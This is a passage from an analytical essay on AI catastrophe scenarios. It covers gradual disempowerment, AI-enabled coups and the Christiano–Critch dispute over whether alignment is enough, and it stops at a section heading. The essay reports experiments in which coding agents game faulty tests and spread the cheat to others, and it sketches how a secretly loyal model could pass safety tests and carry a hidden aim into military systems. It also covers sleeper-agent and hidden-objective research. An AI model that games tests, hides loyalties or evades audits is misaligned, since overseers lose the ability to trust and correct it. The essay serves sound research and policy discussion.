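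For example, suppose a threat grows by 10 units a year, and society can remove 20 units a year minus half the threat's current size. A threat of 18 units shrinks to 17 and then 15.5, while one of 22 grows to 23 and then 24.5. The point of no return is 20 units, when society still has half of its original ability to respond.

### Conflict, resistance and differences between countries

The calculation would come out differently if people fought harder as the threat grew. If society could remove 20 units plus half the size of the threat, it would bring a threat of any size under control. Jedlička (2026) thinks this possibility is largely missing from the gradual accounts. The paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines Kulveit and Kasirzadeh in detail and finds that all of their feedback loops make the danger worse, and that society in their accounts slides towards catastrophe without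 serious opposition.

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, traces the problem to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In his view, people respond to what they believe a technology means for them. A rumour that a healthy bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it. Similarly, people may resist AI because of what they expect it to do, long before it does it. He calls a large enough reaction a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. Predictions of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it by provoking such a reaction.

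He expects organised groups to form on both sides. People whose jobs or companies depend on AI would defend it, perhaps joined by users who had become attached to AI companions. People who had lost work or independence would oppose it. Many of them would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines replaced. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for limits on the use of AI.

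Countries are also likely to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI whenever it chooses. Jedlička therefore doubts that one process will produce the same "global and permanent" result everywhere. If even one large country kept its people in charge, the loss would not be global. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries that hold back lose out to their competitors. That is a serious point in military matters, but countries with very different welfare systems and labour laws have traded and competed for decades without becoming alike.

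The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people would not notice the problem and stop it, and who propose ways to strengthen human control. But they treat resistance mainly as something companies and governments will overcome, and give no comparable account of how it might succeed. This makes the loss of human influence look more certain than their evidence supports.

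### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres in some way, according to a count by the broadcaster CNBC relayed in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one of these votes.

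The issue also mattered in elections for higher office. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, the winning Senate candidate wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost $3.3 billion. The new governor had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is passive. Voters defeated some of the world's richest companies by ordinary democratic means, before AI had caused mass unemployment. Jedlička had said, in a paper published less than three months earlier, that the gradual accounts left out this kind of opposition.

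The votes are weaker evidence that people will prevent disempowerment. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. A company could meet most of these objections by paying for its own power, or by building in another county or country. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the 40 victories do not measure national opinion. And Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that people have lost their influence yet, since voters in 2026 still have jobs and pay taxes, and politicians still need them.

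State or national limits on how companies and governments use AI would be a better test of the gradual accounts. If such limits passed and lasted, those accounts would look much weaker. If the companies built elsewhere and the new officials in Texas dropped their plans, the votes would look more like a delay.

### What happened to earlier movements

Jedlička's historical examples give mixed support to his case. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the industry continued to mechanise. In the Swing Riots, beginning in 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Many went to prison or to penal colonies, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on their old scale. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, while the memory of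 the riots was fresh. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

The longer record is more favourable to him. Over the following century, workers' resistance rarely stopped the machines, but it changed who benefited from them. Workers in industrial countries won unions, pensions and the vote, though in Britain this took several generations.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that these movements succeeded under conditions that AI may remove. Employers needed the strikers, and governments had to rely on soldiers who might sympathise with a crowd. A state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Carvalho adds that AI entertainment and companions could reduce people's desire to protest.

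Much therefore depends on timing. If AI takes many jobs while people still staff the police and the army, there will be a period when the public has both a grievance and the means to act on it. If surveillance and automated policing come first, that period may be short or never come. Kulveit and colleagues do not establish which will happen first, and the order could differ between countries.

Jedlička does not claim that resistance would lead to a good outcome. A failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. Societies have corrected themselves in the past, but he accepts that this does not guarantee they will do so again, since AI may be more capable than the people trying to control it. His paper widens the range of futures to consider but gives no method for judging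 which are likely.

Duvenaud puts the probability of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. This is a personal judgement about disastrous outcomes in general, not gradual disempowerment alone. If gradual disempowerment had to account for all of it, steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 of the argument, which are indispensable, would all have to hold. For the probability of that to be 75 per cent, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely given the ones before it. It is hard to be that confident in step 3, in which people lose their ability to steer institutions that no longer need them. The research on oil states is divided, Norway and Botswana stayed democratic, and no country has yet tried to govern a population whose work it does not need.

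## A small group that seizes power with AI

In March 1920 rebel troops marched into Berlin, the elected government fled, and a provincial official named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. The army's commanders declined to fight the rebels. But Kapp gave up after four days because civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to pay him, and a general strike cut off much of the city's water, electricity and transport.

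An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human cooperation. Wolfgang Kapp's 1920 coup in Berlin collapsed after workers went on strike and civil servants refused his orders. With advanced AI, he might have kept the city running and carried out his orders without them. Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup requires someone who wants power. Its last stage could be over in a day, while gradual disempowerment might take decades.

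Established dictators need other people too. A theory of autocracy described in Fortune (2026) distinguishes regimes by how strong their elites are compared with the leader, who has to accommodate strong elites but can ignore weak ones. Generals and police chiefs are strong largely because of the people they command, so a ruler who could command machines directly would have much less reason to bargain with those officials.

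### Three ways to do without accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest analysis of the danger in *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report for Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think AI could enable a coup even in an established democracy, and they identify three new ways to carry one out.

Political and military leaders could openly replace their staff with AI loyal to them personally. Today, a president's order to arrest the opposition has to pass through lawyers, officers and police, any of whom might object, stall or call a journalist. AI systems might simply carry it out. A leader could defend the change as a way to speed up decisions in wartime, and fear of a rival's automated army could lead the military to accept it before anyone had built safeguards.

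AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its users and obey the law while working for whoever planted the loyalty. Unlike a human spy, who holds one job, a compromised model might work in many institutions at once, with every copy sharing the same hidden aim. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about the heads of AI projects, who control how the models are trained.

The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses human experts in hacking, weapons design, political strategy and persuasion. They could use it to take over the army's drones or to find gaps in a constitution. Exclusive access also makes the other methods easier, because superhuman AI could hide a secret loyalty from human inspectors or advise a president on which officers to replace first.

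In all three cases, fewer people need to know about the plot. If each conspirator has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot with 100 members has only a 13 per cent chance of staying secret, while one with five has a 90 per cent chance.

### From a company to the army

One of the paths that Davidson and colleagues describe begins with a chief executive who orders the company's AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until it reaches military systems that stage a coup. In more detail, it might happen like this:

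1. A company's AI becomes better at AI research than its employees and takes over nearly all of it. Hardly anyone still reads the training code.
2. The chief executive has access to a version of the AI that never refuses a request, which the company keeps for internal tests. The executive tells it to give the next model a hidden loyalty.
3. The next model passes its safety tests, because the AI that planted the loyalty knew what the tests would look for. The new model then trains its own successors in the same way.
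4. The army buys the company's models to run drones and communications, since a rival country is doing something similar.
5. On a chosen day, some of the drones seize government buildings, and the communications network stops passing orders to everyone else.
6. Officials resign and workers strike, as they did in Berlin, but AI does their jobs.

Only one person has to want the coup, and until the fifth step nobody else needs to know about it.

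Researchers have tested small parts of the third step. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

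These experiments show that hidden behaviour can survive training and that good access helps auditors find it. But a secret loyalty would be much harder to maintain than a rule about dates. The model would have to recognise opportunities over several years, pass the loyalty to very different successors, and never reveal it to any user. Nobody has shown that a model can do this. The auditors' success is only partly reassuring, because the people who hid the objective had no superhuman AI to help them.

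### What past coups suggest

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which (227) succeeded. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that whether a coup succeeds depends mainly on what soldiers expect one another to do. Most of them want to avoid fighting their comrades and to be on the winning side, so they support whichever side they think will win.

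Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 3 by joining one that fails, and gets nothing by staying out. Joining is worthwhile only if the coup has more than a 75 per cent chance of success. That chance depends on how many other officers join, so a false announcement of victory can persuade enough of them to join that the coup succeeds. This is why plotters so often head for the radio station first. A broadcast opposing the coup can have the opposite effect. In February 1981 about 200 Spanish civil guards took the parliament hostage, but that night King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to defend the constitution. The coup collapsed the next day.

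This research supports one part of the path above. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces stayed out of the way, so a plotter might need only a fraction of an army's machines. However, other forces often stayed out because soldiers were unsure who was winning or did not want to shoot people they knew. These concerns might not hold back drones under someone else's control, and the drones' operators might have orders to respond at once. A small automated force could therefore meet more resistance than a small human one.

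Singh also found that coups led by top commanders succeed much more often than those led by junior officers, because senior officers can more easily persuade others that the outcome is settled. The head of a technology company, unlike a head of government, has no rank or office that would lead people to accept an announcement of victory.

When a president turns on parliament, the outcome can depend heavily on whether soldiers cooperate. In 1992, Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress with the army's support and stayed in power for eight more years. In December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and within three hours 190 legislators had entered the building and voted to end martial law. Machines that followed Yoon's orders would probably have closed the building before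 the vote.

But most coups have taken place in poor countries or young democracies, so they are weak evidence about rich, old ones. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen, although Turkey's recent history makes this less certain. How reassuring this is depends on why wealth protects democracy. If the reason is that wealthy societies need educated and cooperative workers, AI could remove the protection, though any protection that comes from habits of obeying the law might last longer.

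### Forethought's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Forethought newsletter, November 2026) estimates a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate, by an author who posts as "nonplus", is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people in control of them intend. Power is far less concentrated today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

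The author considers two routes the most likely. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already controls the army and the courts, and so does not need a coup at home. In the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. The company has the best models, while the government has the police, the army and the legal authority to stop the company.

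Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points. This is mainly because a company acting alone has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to intervene. Routes involving a head of government account for more than half of the total, or about 12 to 15 points if none of them is also company-led.

The numbers come partly from the author's overall judgement and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, but about narrower questions. Small changes in these inputs can change the result a lot. If a route has three steps and each has a 50 per cent chance, the route has a 12.5 per cent chance. At 60 per cent per step, the route's chance is almost 22 per cent, and at 40 per cent it is just over 6 per cent. The author therefore gives wide ranges. The figures are more useful for ranking dangers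 than for forecasting, though the ranking is also one person's opinion.

The overall risk is also lower than 23 per cent, because the two assumptions might be false. If superintelligence had a 70 per cent chance of arriving this century, and engineers then had a 60 per cent chance of solving alignment, this kind of takeover with aligned AI would add a little under 10 percentage points to the total risk. Takeovers in which alignment fails would add further risk.

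An alliance between a government and a company is easier to imagine now than it was a few years ago. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, describes the American president and the AI industry as partners in an enormous economic and technological bet, for which neither could plausibly deny responsibility. This is evidence of shared interests but far from evidence of a plot. The companies are also rivals, so a president who favoured one would give the others a strong reason to object.

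### Would a human or an AI takeover be worse?

Davidson and colleagues compare an AI-enabled coup to the AI takeover that Carlsmith and MIRI fear. Superhuman AI seizes power for itself in a takeover and for the small group that controls it in a coup. A model waiting to help its maker take over would look much like one waiting to take over for itself, so the same methods might catch both. The important difference is that a secretly loyal model has a human protector, who may be able to choose the tests and decide who sees the results.

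In an earlier post, Davidson argued that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. People often fall short of their own moral standards, and evolution frequently rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to train AI to be honest and considerate and can watch its behaviour closely. Someone who would seize a country is also likely to be more ruthless than average.

The best counterargument is that an AI that takes over is not a typical AI either. Its developers must have failed to give it the values they wanted, so the good behaviour of ordinary models is little reassurance. MIRI expects such a system to kill everyone. A human dictator would at least want some people to live, and would probably value friendship, pleasure or beauty in ways that other people could recognise. But a dictator can also be sadistic or vengeful, and might create a future worse than extinction.

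An example with invented numbers shows why this dispute is hard to settle. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a flourishing future 100, and a future of widespread cruelty −100.

| Takeover | Possible outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| By an AI | 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 40 | 4 |
| By a person, rarely cruel | 90% chance of 30, 10% chance of −100 | 17 |
| By a person, sometimes cruel | 80% chance of 30, 20% chance of −100 | 4 |
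| By a person, often cruel | 70% chance of 30, 30% chance of −100 | −9 |

The answer depends on how likely extreme cruelty is, and there is little historical evidence about how a dictator with no remaining enemies and no need for anyone's help would behave.

Rose Hadshar, in notes on her *New 80k problem profile*, reports two objections to separating the danger of human takeover from that of AI takeover. The first is that most takeovers would probably involve both ambitious people and power-seeking AI, so it might be impossible to tell at the time which was in charge. The second is that either outcome would destroy most of the future's value. This is a persuasive reason to prevent both, but some safety measures reduce one danger and increase the other. For example, merging all AI developers into a single government project to slow the race would give whoever controlled the project exclusive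 access to its AI.

### What could stop a seizure of power

Most of the possible checks work better against a company than against the head of a government.

| Check | Against the head of a company | Against a head of government |
|---|---|---|
| Police and army | Strong, if they notice in time | Weak, since the leader commands them |
| Courts and legislature | Strong | Depends on whether officials and soldiers obey them |
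| Several independent AI suppliers | Limits the reach of a secret loyalty | Weak if the leader can give orders to all of them |
| Rules built into models | Weak if the company can secretly remove them | Stronger, since the leader needs a developer's help to remove them |
| Outside audits | Strong, with full access | Depends on whether the leader can dismiss the auditors |
| Rival states | Slow to react to events in another country | Little help at home, but the main obstacle to ruling the world |

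Dividing control of military AI among several suppliers may not prevent a coup. Suppose an army buys a third of its drones from each of three companies. A secret loyalty built in at one company would affect only a third of the drones, but that third may be enough for a coup if the rest are waiting for orders from a disabled network. The remaining drones would need separate communications and standing orders to defend the legislature. Those orders would also have to keep a false alarm from starting a battle.

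A rule requiring several people to approve any very large use of computing power would make it harder for one executive to train a secretly loyal model. It would do much less to stop a president who could replace the approvers.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries that the leading company could get so far ahead that the police and the army would have to rely on its AI even for protection against that AI. She considers keeping several companies level, but notes that a closer race leaves less time for safety. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would end exclusive access. This would also put the newest hacking abilities on the market, so it would require good safeguards against misuse. She also proposes that companies train AI to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that prevent the chief executive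 from secretly changing this.

A reader of Cotra's essay thought it more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies and decide what values their models should have. Training AI to obey the law would then help less, because governments can change laws or declare emergencies. A model would need to refuse some orders that looked legal, and developers would have to trust its judgement about which ones. That makes the model harder to correct if its judgement is wrong.

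Anthropic has tried to write such a rule. In January 2026 it published a document setting out the values it wants Claude to have. The document says that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It covers the models Anthropic offers to the public but not some specialised models, which leaves a gap at the second step of the path described above, where the executive turns to a version that never refuses. Developers could close the gap by building in refusals from the start of training, or by deleting such versions as soon as testing ends.

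Auditors can check whether a company keeps its own rules. If an audit had a 75 per cent chance of finding a secret loyalty in a model, three independent audits would all miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But if all three teams relied on the same company's AI to inspect the model, they might miss the loyalty for the same reason, and the chance of all three missing it could stay near 25 per cent.

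Official oversight in the United States is weak by this standard. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the White House Accord does not require companies to report to any public authority. In October, President Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, but the force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

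### Why the checks might hold

A single working check may be enough to stop a small group from seizing power with AI. Other companies, legislators, army officers, judges and foreign governments would all lose from a successful coup. Armies buy equipment slowly and test it for years, and they are unlikely to put all their weapons under one supplier's software. People will probably still maintain the drones, guard the data centres and run the power stations for a long time, and even a handful of them could interrupt a coup in its first hours.

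AI can also help people defend against a seizure of power. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Similar tools could let a small legislative staff read every military software contract. Page contrasts the citizens' use of AI with a scenario in which a state uses it for the kind of surveillance George Orwell imagined in *1984*. Which scenario prevails may depend on whether the public and the legislature get capable AI at about the same time as the executive.

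This argument is convincing for a chief executive who acts alone over the next few years. It is weaker if one company's AI improves so fast that the government has no time to respond, and weaker still for a head of government who dismantles the checks one at a time. Such a leader can appoint loyal judges, replace cautious officers and automate the departments that resist, with a legal justification for each step, so there might be no single day on which soldiers or the public would recognise a coup.

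### Amodei's warning about companies like his own

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed this danger in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He admitted that including AI companies was awkward for him, but pointed out that they control data centres, train the best models and have daily contact with huge numbers of people. He said their governance deserves close scrutiny.

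Amodei wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and to use AI for their own defence. He also wants firm limits on how they use it at home, including a ban on mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Some of this would benefit his company, which sells AI to democratic governments and competes with Chinese developers. The estimates in Forethought's newsletter give some independent support to his ranking, since they also place an autocracy that wins the AI race among the greatest dangers and companies acting alone lower down. But they also place an alliance between an elected leader and an AI company near the top, and supplying democracies with powerful military AI could make such an alliance easier.

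Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over such limits. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. Anthropic lost government business because it refused, which suggests that the limits were more than public relations. But a company that refuses can stop a government only if its competitors also refuse.

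## What the cases share, and whether solving alignment would be enough

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which orders Claude should follow. Making AI obey more reliably would not have settled that dispute, but it would prevent a takeover by misaligned AI and might prevent some of the other catastrophes. In the table below, harm counts as collective only if those who adopt the technology also end up worse off, as the herders do in Hardin's pasture.

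| Case | Early adoption pays | Harm is collective | Leaving is costly | Power is entrenched | Needs misaligned AI? | What would make it irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the AI | Yes | AI can defeat any attempt to correct it |
| Social media and AI assistants | Yes | For many users | Yes | Weak evidence | No | Institutions can no longer tell good advice from bad |
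| Race between developers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one that stops alone | Not necessary | Usually | The disaster itself |
| Replacement of workers | Yes | Yes, unless AI becomes very cheap | Partly | Only if owners gain | No | Workers lose their leverage before governments act |
| Market concentration | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | The state cannot replace its supplier |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by whoever or whatever controls the AI | No | AI replaces people in nearly everything, including the use of force |
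| AI-enabled coup | Yes, for the plotters | No | Only because of force | Yes | No, it needs obedient AI | Machines do the work of soldiers, police and officials |

An AI takeover is the only technical case, but it has all four parts. Developers and their customers profit from a risky system, everyone shares the danger, and an economy that relies on the system would suffer without it. Unlike in the other cases, power ends up with the AI instead of its owners.

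The race between developers is a social case, but in most models of it the disaster is a technical failure, in which a developer builds an AI too hastily to be able to control it. If alignment were easy and reliable, developers would gain little by skipping it, and much of this danger would disappear.

The coup fits the dynamic worst. The plotters gain from it, so the harm is not strictly collective, and better alignment would help them because they need AI that obeys.

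Most entries in the last column depend on AI being able to do the work that once gave people leverage. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He expected that they could not reverse this later, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems, by then far more powerful than people, would not want it reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a strict test for permanence. Dependence on TikTok or a chatbot falls far short of it. Delegation alone does not meet it either, because people may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

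### Christiano's and Critch's stories

Whether alignment would be enough has been disputed since two blog posts told similar stories but gave different diagnoses. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expected AI to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, and he rejected the usual picture of a malicious machine that quickly overpowers its makers. Trial and error can reveal how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police forces would use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, which would eventually mean hiding failures and silencing citizens. People would notice that something was wrong, but the system would become too complicated for them to fix.

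Christiano's second failure is more sudden. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would perform well because good performance would earn them more influence. They would behave until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack left society unable to recover from a widespread breakdown. Some systems would then fail or stop cooperating, others would follow, and people would lose control.

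Much of this resembles a social account, since companies adopt what is profitable, people get richer for a while, and countries that hold back fall behind. But Christiano wrote that these would be the most important problems if people failed to solve alignment.

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that alignment would not be enough. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, describes a "production web" that forms as follows:

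1. Companies buy software that does most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind.
2. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they negotiate faster. Mines, builders, power suppliers and robot factories come to need nothing from anyone else.
3. Goods become very cheap, so courts see no harm to consumers and regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing.
4. People realise that the companies no longer serve them, but by then they depend on them for food and power.
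5. The companies use up farmland, water and eventually oxygen.

In other versions of the story, AI replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of losing their business, but the ending is the same. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking, and it hardly matters who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote under the username tkgilbert that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, may explain such a failure better than the choices of any one firm.

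Critch did not dismiss work on individual systems. He called it complementary to reducing competitive pressure and thought that both were arguably necessary.

### Would loyal AI prevent the disaster?

Commenters objected that the machines in Critch's story are plainly misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the machines do not serve even their own users and owners. Christiano asked why shareholders would end up with nothing if every system worked for them. When food and oxygen ran short, an AI that worked for the shareholders would put as much effort into securing supplies for them as it had put into building factories.

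Critch replied that the owners would have stopped supervising their automated chief executive. At first it would meet the board regularly, but the meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell it to act without them, even after it warned that its decisions might drift from what the board wanted. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but they would fail to reach an agreement. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

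This dispute is partly about words, because Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. If an AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of making each decision the way its owners would want, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting all of 10,000 independent decisions right. But most wrong decisions would be minor, and a loyal AI would help to correct them, so this doesn't show that nearly aligned systems lead to disaster.

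A more important disagreement is about how much it costs to keep serving people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He imagined someone who saves 95 per cent of their income in an economy where the average is 99 per cent, and estimated that their share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third. Critch feared that small advantages would add up without becoming alarming enough for governments to act.

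It matters a great deal how much consulting people slows a company's growth. If the company grows by 9 per cent a year and a rival that started at the same size grows by 10 per cent, the company will be about a quarter smaller than the rival after 30 years, but it could survive. If the rival instead doubles every year and the company doubles every two years, the rival will be 32 times larger after ten years. Nobody has measured which example is closer to an economy run by AI.

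Carl Shulman, who helped develop the first model of the AI race, gave the best argument that loyal AI would be enough. He argued that a few governments control most of the world's wealth and military power, and that if their AI advisers honestly told them unregulated competition would kill everyone, including themselves, they would have the motive and the means to stop it. He thought reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk, though he accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks.

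Another participant suggested that loyal but incompetent AI might commit each side to automatic retaliation and so start a war nobody wanted. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would completely hand over such decisions to systems that could not foresee the danger. Critch's story of an accidental war requires only a malfunctioning attack detector and two countries that deter each other with threats of annihilation.

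The social cases partly support Shulman's argument. The students who want TikTok gone, the heads of AI companies and the firms in the layoff model already know about the danger, so a warning from an AI would tell them little. They need a way to make promises that others can trust, and aligned AI might help. For example, an AI auditor that every firm trusted could check how much each automates without revealing trade secrets.

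Timing also matters, because high switching costs can keep even a perfectly organised group in a trap. A warning before adoption could prevent this, but afterwards it might be useless even if it is accurate.

Loyal AI also serves its own user, so it would not stop a president who was planning a coup, and it might advise the owner of an automated company to oppose any tax that would help everyone else. Shulman's argument is therefore most convincing when a disaster would hurt the powerful as well.

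The same point counts against Critch's ending. Owners with truly loyal AI would keep enough farmland and oxygen for themselves, so it is hard to see how competition alone would kill everyone. Competition could still leave people who own nothing without any influence, much as in Carvalho's worst case. If that loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if every AI had served its owner faithfully.

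More recent statements have not resolved the dispute. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (November 2026), reports that Christiano warned on a podcast that progress could be extremely fast, perhaps with superintelligent AI researchers within a year. In 2019 Christiano wrote that very fast progress would make his expectations look more like the familiar sudden takeover. Such progress would also leave governments less time to act on any good advice AI gave them.

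The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* supports Critch's side by arguing that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. In one of its examples, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. This supports the general claim, but criminals directed the campaign, so it does not show competition driving loyal agents to cause harm. In August 2026, Anthropic gave closer support for the production web when it predicted that some institutions would come to consist only of AI agents, wherever agents are faster or cheaper. That is a forecast, and it does not imply that such institutions would stop serving people.

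### How technical and social causes combine

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later proposed a classification that depends less on what "misaligned" means. They first ask whether one group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the technology. If not, they classify the problem as diffuse responsibility. Their real example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage.

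If one group is accountable, four more questions follow. Did its members expect the technology to have a major effect on society? Did they expect serious danger, did they intend harm, and did they act for a state? The answers give five more types:

- harm that is bigger than expected
- harm that is worse than expected
- wilful indifference
- criminal use as a weapon
- use as a weapon by a state

This scheme can classify harm from a misaligned AI under more than one type. If the AI takes over without warning, the type is "worse than expected". If its developer saw the danger and released it for profit, as Carlsmith expects some to do, the type is "wilful indifference". The classification helps to assign responsibility, but two disasters of the same type may need different engineering solutions.

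Experiments with AI agents show how an institution can bring out misbehaviour that testing one agent at a time would miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told the agent to report if the task was impossible. Agents that cheated wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

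Agents in teams could read a file that listed their teammates' code and usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Vaid also linked agents into 12 networks of 256 agents each, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The main results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were as follows.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work on file | 4% |
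| In a team, after a teammate's cheat had passed the check | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat | 34% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Each network began with one planted cheater. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds if honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12 per cent if they posted warnings. In teams, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the check had accepted a cheat, compared with 20 per cent if the file did not say whether the cheat had passed.

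The results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An earlier study by other researchers found that a different Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI competitor, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

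Both sides of the dispute can use these findings. The way the group judged work had a large effect, since the models and the rule against cheating stayed the same while the record of accepted work changed. But the agents were breaking a clear instruction, which is misalignment, and a model that followed the instruction resisted the group's influence. The study therefore does not test Critch's claim about loyal agents. It does suggest that developers could change the models by training them to report faulty tests, and that users could change the institution by accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

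A Google DeepMind study partly addresses the concern that the cheats were planted. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems, and one of them found a way to exploit the scoring system without any prompting. The exploit spread through a shared library and then through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others objected. The agents had a channel for reporting problems, but nobody actively monitored it.

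AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combines racing, misalignment and concentrated power on a much larger scale. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its research while a Chinese rival follows closely. The American company's researchers then find evidence that their best model is deceiving them, and a small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

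In one of the story's two endings, the committee continues because it fears China. The model builds a successor that is loyal to it, governments and armies come to rely on that successor, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and researchers build models they can understand and control. Alignment succeeds, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in history. A scenario can't show how likely these events are, but it shows why ending the race, solving alignment and limiting the committee's power are separate tasks.

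### When one remedy makes another problem worse

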